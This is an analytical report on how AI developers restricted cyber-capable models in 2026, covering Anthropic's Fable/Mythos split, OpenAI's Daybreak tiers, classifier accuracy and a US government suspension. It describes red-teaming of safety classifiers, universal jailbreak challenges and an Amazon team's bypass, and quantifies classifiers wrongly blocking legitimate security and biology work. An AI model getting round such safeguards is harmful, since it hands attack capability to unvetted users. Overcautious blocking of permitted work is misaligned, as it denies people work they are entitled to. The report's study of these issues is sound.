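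Some press accounts mixed up the two counts. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* said all 10,000 flaws were in open-source projects and compared them with 97 patches. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) compares the 97 patches with 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers, apparently of every severity, which gives a repair rate of about 6 per cent. The rate for high and critical flaws alone was 14 per cent.

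Both rates were bound to look low so early. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thought it was missing some unannounced patches. But it also said volunteers could not keep up and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

This complicates the argument for giving defenders a head start, because they gain nothing from knowing about a flaw until they fix it. Companies repairing their own code had an easier time. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Opus 4.7, which was generally available. Those flaws may have been simpler or less serious, but the comparison suggests that in May many organisations needed programmers to fix flaws more than access to Mythos Preview.

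### Lowering the ability itself

Anthropic also tried a third approach with Opus 4.7, released on 16 April. It aimed to make the model worse at hacking but as good as possible at everything else. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. If that worked, a company could sell the model to anyone, without identity checks or a list of partners.

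Anthropic said only that it had tried to limit Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities, and its published results do not show whether it succeeded. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 per cent, against 73.8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 83.1 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to the security blog post *Two Red Bars. Read the chart end to end*. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, rose by almost 11 points. Since security skill normally grows with coding skill, the flat CyberGym score could mean that Anthropic limited the model's security skill.

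Opus 4.7's lower score on CyberGym may have other causes, though. The model also lost 4.4 points on a test of web research, an ability Anthropic did not claim to have reduced on purpose. Scores also depend on how Anthropic runs the test. hugobowne's *Section 3*, a summary of the technical report on Mythos Preview, gives Opus 4.6 only 67 per cent on CyberGym. The reported score for Opus 4.6 rose by about seven points between two Anthropic documents published nine days apart, ten times the drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the reduction.

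Anthropic did not rely on limits to Opus 4.7's knowledge alone. It also released the model with classifiers that blocked risky security requests, and with the first version of the Cyber Verification Program for professionals whose work the classifiers obstructed. A refusal was therefore more likely to come from a classifier than from a gap in the model's knowledge. The blog post advised security teams to keep using Opus 4.6 for offensive work, but that advice soon went out of date as older models left the market.

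In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi judged Opus 4.7's security skills to be similar to those of Opus 4.6 and well short of Mythos Preview's. thezvi also pointed out that Anthropic had still not added cybersecurity to the main risks it assessed when deciding on a release. Anthropic had just held back its best model because of cyber risk, apparently as a matter of judgement, since no written threshold required it.

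### Invitation or verification

OpenAI defended its programme on principle, saying it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear criteria that software could eventually apply without a person choosing who gets access. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, Fouad Matin, one of OpenAI's security researchers, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers". The remark appeared to be aimed at Anthropic, which he did not name.

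The criticism has some merit. Most of Glasswing's launch partners were among the largest technology companies in the world. Three of them, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, sell security products, and they got a stronger model than any their smaller competitors could buy. Large companies also already have the most security staff. A regional hospital or a town's water supplier has few, and in April it could not have got Mythos Preview even by proving its identity.

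Anthropic answered that it had chosen which software to secure, and that large companies were included because they maintain that software. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital is safer as soon as it installs the update, even if it has neither access to the model nor staff who can use it. AWS gave the same reason for prioritizing companies and open-source maintainers whose software affects hundreds of millions of users. The argument is strong for shared software, but it does not extend to the hospital's own booking system, which Microsoft will not check.

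OpenAI's first list of supporters also looked much like Anthropic's. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) named 17 organisations, of which eight were banks or investment firms and five were also Glasswing launch partners. Smaller security firms, including Socket and Trail of Bits, received grants. The main difference between the two programmes was OpenAI's thousands of verified individuals, who do not appear on such lists. They did not get the most permissive model, however, because OpenAI picked the users for that model itself, much as Anthropic did.

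OpenAI wrote that wider access would depend on knowing who is using the model, what system they are targeting and whether they have permission. An identity check establishes only the first. A criminal with no record can pass, and so can an employee who plans to steal from their employer. The check mainly deters people who fear being traced, and it gives OpenAI a name if something goes wrong. It also keeps out honest security researchers who work under pseudonyms, a common practice in the field.

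With 50 partners, Anthropic could know each organisation and what it planned to scan. That may be why it could offer Mythos Preview through three outside cloud platforms, although OpenAI expected to have trouble seeing what users did on such platforms. The weakness of this approach is that Anthropic sells to the organisations it selects, and outsiders have to trust its estimate of whose software matters most. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work, which is similar to what Stanford researchers proposed for early access in 2021.

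The two companies disagreed most sharply about safeguards. In April, OpenAI said that its existing safeguards reduced cyber risk enough to support broad release of its current models, and that it expected versions of them to be enough for stronger future models. In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. OpenAI's position supported selling a model widely and verifying the users who needed more access. But if Anthropic was right, a public release would have given attackers the same capabilities, and verifying legitimate users would not have prevented this.

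Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks and that its release did not lead to a catastrophe. AISI's results are consistent with the benchmark claim, at least for the version of Mythos Preview it tested in April. On the sceptics' view, Glasswing's partners had access to this level of capability little more than two weeks before the general public.

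The second half is weaker. A few weeks without reported attacks are weak evidence, because attacks can take months to discover. GPT-5.5 was also sold with its safeguards on, so its users were more restricted than Glasswing partners. The lack of reported attacks may even be evidence that OpenAI's safeguards worked. Still, it counts somewhat against Anthropic's view that nobody could yet release such a model safely.

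Willison sided with Anthropic, calling extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. He relied partly on accounts from software maintainers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said the AI-written reports he saw had once been obviously wrong, but real findings had begun to arrive about a month earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used tool curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. These accounts show that the danger was real, but they also suggest that people were finding serious flaws before Glasswing began, many of them presumably with models anyone could buy.

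Selection by invitation was also hard to scale, as Anthropic acknowledged. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. It had taken eight weeks to add 150, and at that pace admitting the first 100,000 would take about a century. Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. It planned to keep adding partners to Glasswing and to expand the Cyber Verification Program, where security professionals could apply without an invitation.

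## June to November 2026: public and restricted versions of the same model

In early June 2026 Anthropic was still admitting organisations to Mythos Preview by invitation, which it knew would not scale. On 9 June it released one new model under two names. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers kept it from doing offensive security work and most biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it.

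Anthropic had said weeks earlier that no company had safeguards strong enough for a model like this. It now judged its own to be ready, though stricter than it would have liked. In the month before launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Apart from a suspension in June, which followed a government order, Fable has stayed on general sale, and Anthropic has updated both versions twice.

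| Release | What the public version diverts | Who can use the restricted version | Fallback model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | Offensive security, finding vulnerabilities, most biology and chemistry | Glasswing partners | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Penetration testing, exploits, scanning of compiled programs, life science research | Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, at first only in US organisations | Opus 4.8 for security, Opus 5 for biology |
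| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | High-risk security tasks such as penetration testing and exploits, most biology research | Organisations that pass one of two verification programmes | Opus 4.8 for security, Opus 5 for biology |

The public and restricted versions cost the same, so approved users pay nothing extra for fewer blocks. By November the price was $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). That is about a third of what Glasswing partners would have paid for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out.

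### What happens to a request

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant built on Fable 5.2, and a user pastes in the code for a web shop's login page. If she asks Fable to tidy the code, it answers. If she asks whether the page has any vulnerabilities, Fable should answer that too, although in June the classifier would have diverted the question. If she then asks for a working exploit, the classifier blocks Fable's response and Opus 4.8 responds instead.

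The classifier monitors both the user's requests and Fable's output, so it can intervene after an answer has begun. Anthropic places requests on a range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between. In June, it counted looking for vulnerabilities as ambiguous. Anthropic sets the classifier to block harmful and ambiguous requests, as well as some that are probably harmless. It calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

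The margin exists because classifiers make mistakes. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, may get answers only to requests inside the margin, which would do little harm.

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal. That is surely right for a chemistry student, but the fallback may make little difference to a penetration tester, because Opus 4.8 has its own security classifiers and might block the exploit too. The fallback model is also meant to be worse at dangerous work. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

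Anthropic promised to tell users whenever Fable hands over to another model, but at first it did not do so for one set of safeguards, which covered requests about developing frontier language models. Two days after launch, Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026), the document that reports a model's safety tests, and these requests now trigger a fallback to an Opus model, as requests caught by the other safeguards do. Tech Jack Solutions reported that users could now see when a request was flagged and that Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The company also pointed out that showing the flag does not change how often the classifier is wrong.

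Diverting requests to a fallback model makes a product harder to test. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because so many of their requests were diverted. On ProgramBench, a programming test, every task went to the fallback model. A business that chose Fable 5 for its score on such a test would be judging it partly by the performance of the fallback, Opus 4.8. IntuitionLabs (2026), which writes for life science companies, advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback for each analysis, and to repeat important analyses.

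OpenAI's safeguards can also reroute a request to a fallback model. They may instead slow the request down or block it, in which case the customer's software can receive an error labelled "cyber_policy", according to OpenAI. Sometimes the model itself declines to help, without a separate system intervening. An error visibly stops the product until the customer's software handles it. Because a fallback keeps the product running, a drop in quality may go unnoticed unless the developer has written code to detect it.

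### Who can use Mythos

Security teams apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, whose requirements for penetration testers are in the first section. Anthropic first ran the program as a free scheme with a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* to widen security access on those models within weeks, and on Mythos later. In October, it introduced the current three tiers, which cover Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and later models. Applicants can use any paid Claude plan, including individual plans, Anthropic's developer console or a linked cloud account.

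Biologists waited longer. For years Anthropic's classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5 it began to divert most biology and chemistry questions, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and the models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one of its tests, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models did this better than sophisticated specialized protein models, without any specific training. That skill is valuable to gene therapy companies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

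Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Members use Mythos with safeguards adjusted for professional research and development, while other safeguards, including those for cybersecurity, stay on. In September, IntuitionLabs described the programme as invitation-only. By November, life science researchers could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Scientists outside the programme still get an Opus model for professional biology and drug development, whatever their credentials. Anthropic offered researchers credits and discounts in the meantime, but these do not give them access to Mythos for this work.

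OpenAI requires similar evidence for its life sciences scheme. An applicant must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, the authority to apply on behalf of their institution, and a biological research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI may also ask for further documents. A scientist without an institution would have trouble meeting these conditions.

Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 even if they do not belong to the Cyber Verification Program, by running it inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and checks whether they have been fixed, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic relies on the product to limit the work, so it does not have to vet these customers for open-ended use of the model. A company that only wants to find flaws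 in its own code may not need to apply to the program.

Businesses that needed zero data retention could not use either version in June. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic through other companies' clouds, to detect attacks spread over many requests and find requests it had blocked by mistake. It promised to log all staff access to the data and not to train on it.

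In September Anthropic announced a remedy, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, where automated monitoring runs on them. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said the system would arrive in phases from the autumn, and that eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention until then. In November Anthropic made a similar allowance for members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero data retention and wanted to use Mythos 5.2. The system gives customers much more privacy, but Anthropic has to rely on them to investigate their own staff.

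### OpenAI's Critical model

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement in a different way. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026). This level covers extreme abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI sold Astra despite the rating because it judged that the model had the safeguards the framework requires. It began the rollout two days later with selected organisations, and planned to extend it within days to paying ChatGPT users and API customers. The public version refuses advanced security requests.

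On the same day as OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released, but placed it in the lower category of cyber risk in its compliance framework. Both companies then handled access to their models in much the same way. Customers therefore can't infer much from a developer's risk rating about how much of a model they will be able to use.

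Customers who want fewer refusals from Astra must apply to Daybreak, and the tier they need depends on the model.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
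| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue approval has therefore become less useful with each generation, and it has no effect on GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor OpenAI offered after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users and suggests they use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna for now.

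GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, can find and exploit security flaws, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI offers it only to organisations that already have Red approval and pass another review. In Anthropic's published results, GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 per cent on CyScenarioBench, a security test, and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent. The two companies' scores come from different tasks, so they do not show which model is better.

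The conditions become stricter with each level of access.

| Level | Who can get it | Account, project and network | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, individual | Adults with an eligible paid plan and a verified identity | Advanced Account Security and at least one physical security key | Not included |
| Blue, organisation | Organisations whose administrator has submitted an application | An owner turns it on for chosen staff or for specific API projects, never the default project | Needs a separate arrangement |
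| Red | Approved businesses and enterprises | The same controls, set to Red | Needs a separate arrangement |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with approval for this model | The same controls, plus a verified security setup; API requests must come from an approved network address | Possible through the API only with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |

Freelance testers can't apply for Red, though OpenAI has made some exceptions for individuals. Even Blue requires a passkey that can't be copied off a physical device, so the phone-stored passkeys many people use to log in don't count. A user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. After a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals and told them to apply again, with no guarantee that they would get it back.

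To use Daybreak, an organisation's owner must create a separate project for security work, turn on the right level and issue a new key. The software must also request Daybreak by name each time. If it doesn't, GPT-6.1 Terra responds with standard safeguards. It may still answer ordinary questions well, so the team may not notice the missing setting until the model refuses something. Customers on Amazon Bedrock have fewer models to choose from, because OpenAI lists Bedrock identifiers only for GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red.

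Google also limited initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Limited access can also result from a shortage of computing capacity rather than a safety decision. At launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks because it expected more demand than it could serve. The two kinds of limit look alike to a customer on the waiting list, but a company can end a shortage by buying more computers. A safety restriction may last until somebody builds better safeguards.

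### How well classifiers work

All these arrangements depend on classifiers that distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones, and most of the evidence about these classifiers comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, describes the early work. They wrote a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, called a "constitution", and had a language model generate many examples of each. They then used the examples to train two classifiers, one to check requests and one to check a model's answers as it writes them.

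Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks most of the forbidden content. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers then built a milder one, which cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. In a public challenge that Anthropic opened in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

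By January 2026, classifiers that guard against jailbreaks needed much less computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, describes a system in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more computing power. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the researchers' baseline classifier and refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic. More than 1,700 hours of red-teaming suggested strong protection against universal jailbreaks.

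Those low refusal rates do not apply to Fable. The earlier classifiers mainly screened for requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, whereas Fable's also cover much ordinary security work. At launch, Fable's classifiers diverted requests in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure counts sessions, not requests, and includes correct diversions, so it does not measure how often requests were wrongly blocked.

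The tests of Fable 5's resistance were encouraging. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks in a bug bounty, and they found no universal one in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defences, some of them using any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. In Anthropic's tests of attack tasks, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. The UK's AI Security Institute did try to evade them, and made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Its result deserves particular weight because the Institute is not selling the model.

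After Amazon researchers reported a narrower bypass in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both sets were extremely strong. But the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

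Anthropic has found no "critical-severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. Its proposed severity scale is based on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how hard it is to discover. The finding therefore doesn't rule out jailbreaks that work reliably, since one could rate below critical if weaker models could do the same thing.

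### Fewer blocks, and why

Anthropic improved the biology classifier first, rewriting its constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier on new examples. The new version fired 85 per cent less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. It still diverted professional research, as Anthropic intended, so the change helped patients and students but did little for drug companies.

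After criticism from developers, Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5.1 claimed about 60 per cent fewer false positives in cybersecurity, meaning harmless requests wrongly flagged. Elsewhere the post applied the figure to interventions per session in Claude Code, as did Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Part of the reduction came from a rule change that let Fable look for vulnerabilities, which benefits customers but does not make the classifier more accurate.

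Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which presumably included the classifier added after the Amazon report. Some of the improvement may therefore have reversed July's increase in false positives. Not all of it did, because Anthropic also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The classifiers on Fable 5.1 were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

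Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across its app, Claude Code and its office product Cowork. Security blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent. If nearly all blocks were of these two kinds, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for security. Help Net Security reported the 55 per cent as a fall in all blocks, but Business Today reported it as a fall in unnecessary ones. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but no outside measurement confirms this or the fall in blocks.

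Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so comparing their scores gives another way to measure how much wrong blocks reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. The safeguards therefore lowered the score by about five points on the first test and less than one on the second. These results suggest that most customers lose little performance, and that the loss falls on those whose work resembles an attack. They do not show that the loss shrank between versions 5.1 and 5.2, because the tests were different.

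### A million requests

Even an accurate classifier mostly blocks innocent people if attacks are rare. Suppose that a developer receives a million requests, of which 0.1 per cent, or 1,000, are harmful. The classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. (These numbers are invented, since developers do not publish the real ones.)

The classifier blocks 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 4,995 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Therefore, 84 per cent of the 5,945 blocks affect legitimate users, although the classifier wrongly blocks only one legitimate request in 200.

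The share of blocks that are wrong depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 1 per cent of requests were harmful, the same classifier would block 9,500 harmful requests and 4,950 harmless ones, so only 34 per cent of its blocks would be wrong. A developer that does not know how many of its users are attackers therefore cannot tell from the number of blocks how well its classifier performs.

If the developer cuts wrong blocks by 55 per cent and still catches 950 harmful requests, wrong blocks fall to about 2,248, which is still 70 per cent of all blocks. If the 55 per cent refers to all blocks, as in Help Net Security's account, the total falls to about 2,675. With the same 950 correct blocks, about 1,725 would be wrong, or 64 per cent. Customers would notice the improvement in both cases, but most blocked requests would still be harmless.

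The classifier can be worth using even if a high share of its blocks are wrong. In the example it stops 950 harmful requests, and the people it wrongly blocks may only get a weaker answer. Its value depends on how much damage each harmful request could do. Blocks also affect some users more than others. At the original rate, about 0.6 per cent of requests trigger a block. If blocks were random, a chat of eight requests would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing one, and an agent session of 100 requests would have about a 45 per cent chance. Real blocks cluster around certain topics, so the chance would be lower for most agents and much higher for a security agent.

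Vetting helps because it gives the developer information that the request does not contain. Suppose 20,000 of the legitimate requests come from professional security testers. Their requests look like attacks, so the classifier wrongly blocks 15 per cent of them, or 3,000, which is more than half of all its wrong blocks. The developer can verify these testers and stop blocking them without changing the protection for everyone else.

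| | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 950 | 4,995 | 84% |
| Wrong blocks cut by 55% | 950 | 2,248 | 70% |
| Testers verified, classifier unchanged | 950 | 1,995 | 68% |
| Both | 950 | 898 | 49% |

In this example, verifying one small group has a slightly larger effect than the 55 per cent improvement in the classifier. It also helps the people a better classifier can help least.

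The table assumes that no attacker gains access to an approved account. If 20 of the 1,000 harmful requests came from such accounts, the 19 that the classifier would otherwise have blocked would get through, raising the total from 50 to 69. Those 19 might also be the most dangerous, since someone who steals a verified tester's login probably has a target in mind. Physical keys and approved network addresses make theft harder, but they don't stop an approved tester from using the model for crime. That is one reason to keep some safeguards on after approval, as OpenAI does even for Daybreak Red.

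## When governments take over or enforce a voluntary limit

Until June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided who could use their restricted models. That month the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launch. It then decided which organisations could have Mythos 5 back and which could try OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A government can also sue a developer over its safety promises without changing the developer's limits, as California did in November.

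### From the executive order to the release of Sol

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | The president's general authority; developers take part by choice | None at first |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | Everyone loses both models |
| 26 June | The department exempts approved partners | A second letter under the same law | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5 |
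| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol | A government request, with no order | About 20 approved customers get Sol |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | Withdrawal of the licence requirement | Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases Sol to the public | The administration's approval, with no formal licence | Anyone can use Sol |

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the government no new power over AI companies. It expressly rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence for new models. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary review instead.

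The Commerce Department acted long before those 60 days were up. On the evening of Friday 12 June it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for particular dealings. The department often uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

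Customers had no warning. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a business that had built on Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8, but it had to switch that evening or go without. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that companies also had to consider whether they would need to know the nationality of everyone using their AI tools. One customer, Legion LegalTech, had employees in Canada and sued to overturn the order.

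The department's legal grounds were shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule that lets the department require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had supported a worldwide restriction of this kind before.

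The department also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power. By lifting the controls after 18 days, the department may have avoided a ruling on whether it had the power.

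### The security case for the suspension

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. The department acted after officials learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. If such a bypass gave the public the abilities that Anthropic reserved for approved users of Mythos 5, separating the two versions would serve no purpose.

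Officials had reasons to take that possibility seriously. In May, Anthropic had said that no company had strong enough safeguards for such a model. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said Amodei had in effect told Washington in April that he had built a cyber weapon (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Anthropic also expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who heard of a bypass three days after launch could not know how extensive it was, and people who used it in the meantime would keep whatever they had learned.

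The evidence about this particular bypass was much weaker. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the flaws as minor and already known, and said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed the same level of ability. Anthropic later found in tests that several less capable models could identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond what other public models already posed.

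A pause of a few days to check the report would have been easy to defend, but eighteen days is harder to justify because officials could have given the same code to GPT-5.5 and compared the results. Export law was also a poor fit for the problem, since an American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one.

Anthropic accepted in its statement that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so under a law with a fair and transparent process. It objected that nearly all new releases would stop if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak. That is probably right, because developers have not found a way to prevent every narrow jailbreak.

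### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, returned first. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for the model, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had far stronger safeguards. This sequence makes sense if officials trusted the chosen organisations more than they trusted the classifiers. Ordinary software companies still had access to neither model.

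Fable 5 returned on 1 July to Anthropic's own app and developer platform. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and then had to buy usage credits. Overseas partners in Project Glasswing waited longest for Mythos 5, which on 9 July was still open only to a small set of American organisations, according to Quartz (2026).

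Besides training the stricter classifier, which flagged more ordinary coding work, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. No statute required these commitments, but Anthropic made them while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market.

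### OpenAI's approved customers

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI received a request rather than an order. It had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before launch, and officials asked it to start with a small group of customers. OpenAI shared the customers' names with the government, which approved access one customer at a time, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

Neither the request nor Trump's order bound OpenAI, but the request would have been hard to refuse. The Commerce Department had shut off the best models of OpenAI's main rival two weeks earlier, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was now negotiating with OpenAI as well.

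In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but said it should not become the "long-term default". It argued that government approval kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including developers, businesses, security teams and partners abroad.

OpenAI had used approved access itself in May, when it chose who could use GPT-5.5-Cyber. That limit affected only the most sensitive security work, and everyone else could still buy GPT-5.5. But the government's list covered all uses of Sol, so a company that wanted it to write accounting software had to wait because the model was also good at finding security flaws. OpenAI had not named any of the approved customers by the day of the announcement, and outsiders could not tell why officials had chosen them.

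Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that appointees were deciding "company by company" who got a new model, without a law or oversight. The same officials could favour friendly companies or punish critics, and Anthropic was already suing the government over its treatment by the Defense Department. Nothing made public shows that officials chose Sol's customers for political reasons, but outsiders could not find out if they had, because the list was unpublished.

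In the government's defense, the restriction was brief. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Sol, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and the public got the model after 13 days. Altman called the process a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI fixed them. If the review caught a serious fault, the wait was worth it. Without a published account of what the reviewers found, customers cannot judge whether it did.

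### A review of up to 30 days

The voluntary framework designed under the June order was supposed to make such reviews predictable. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

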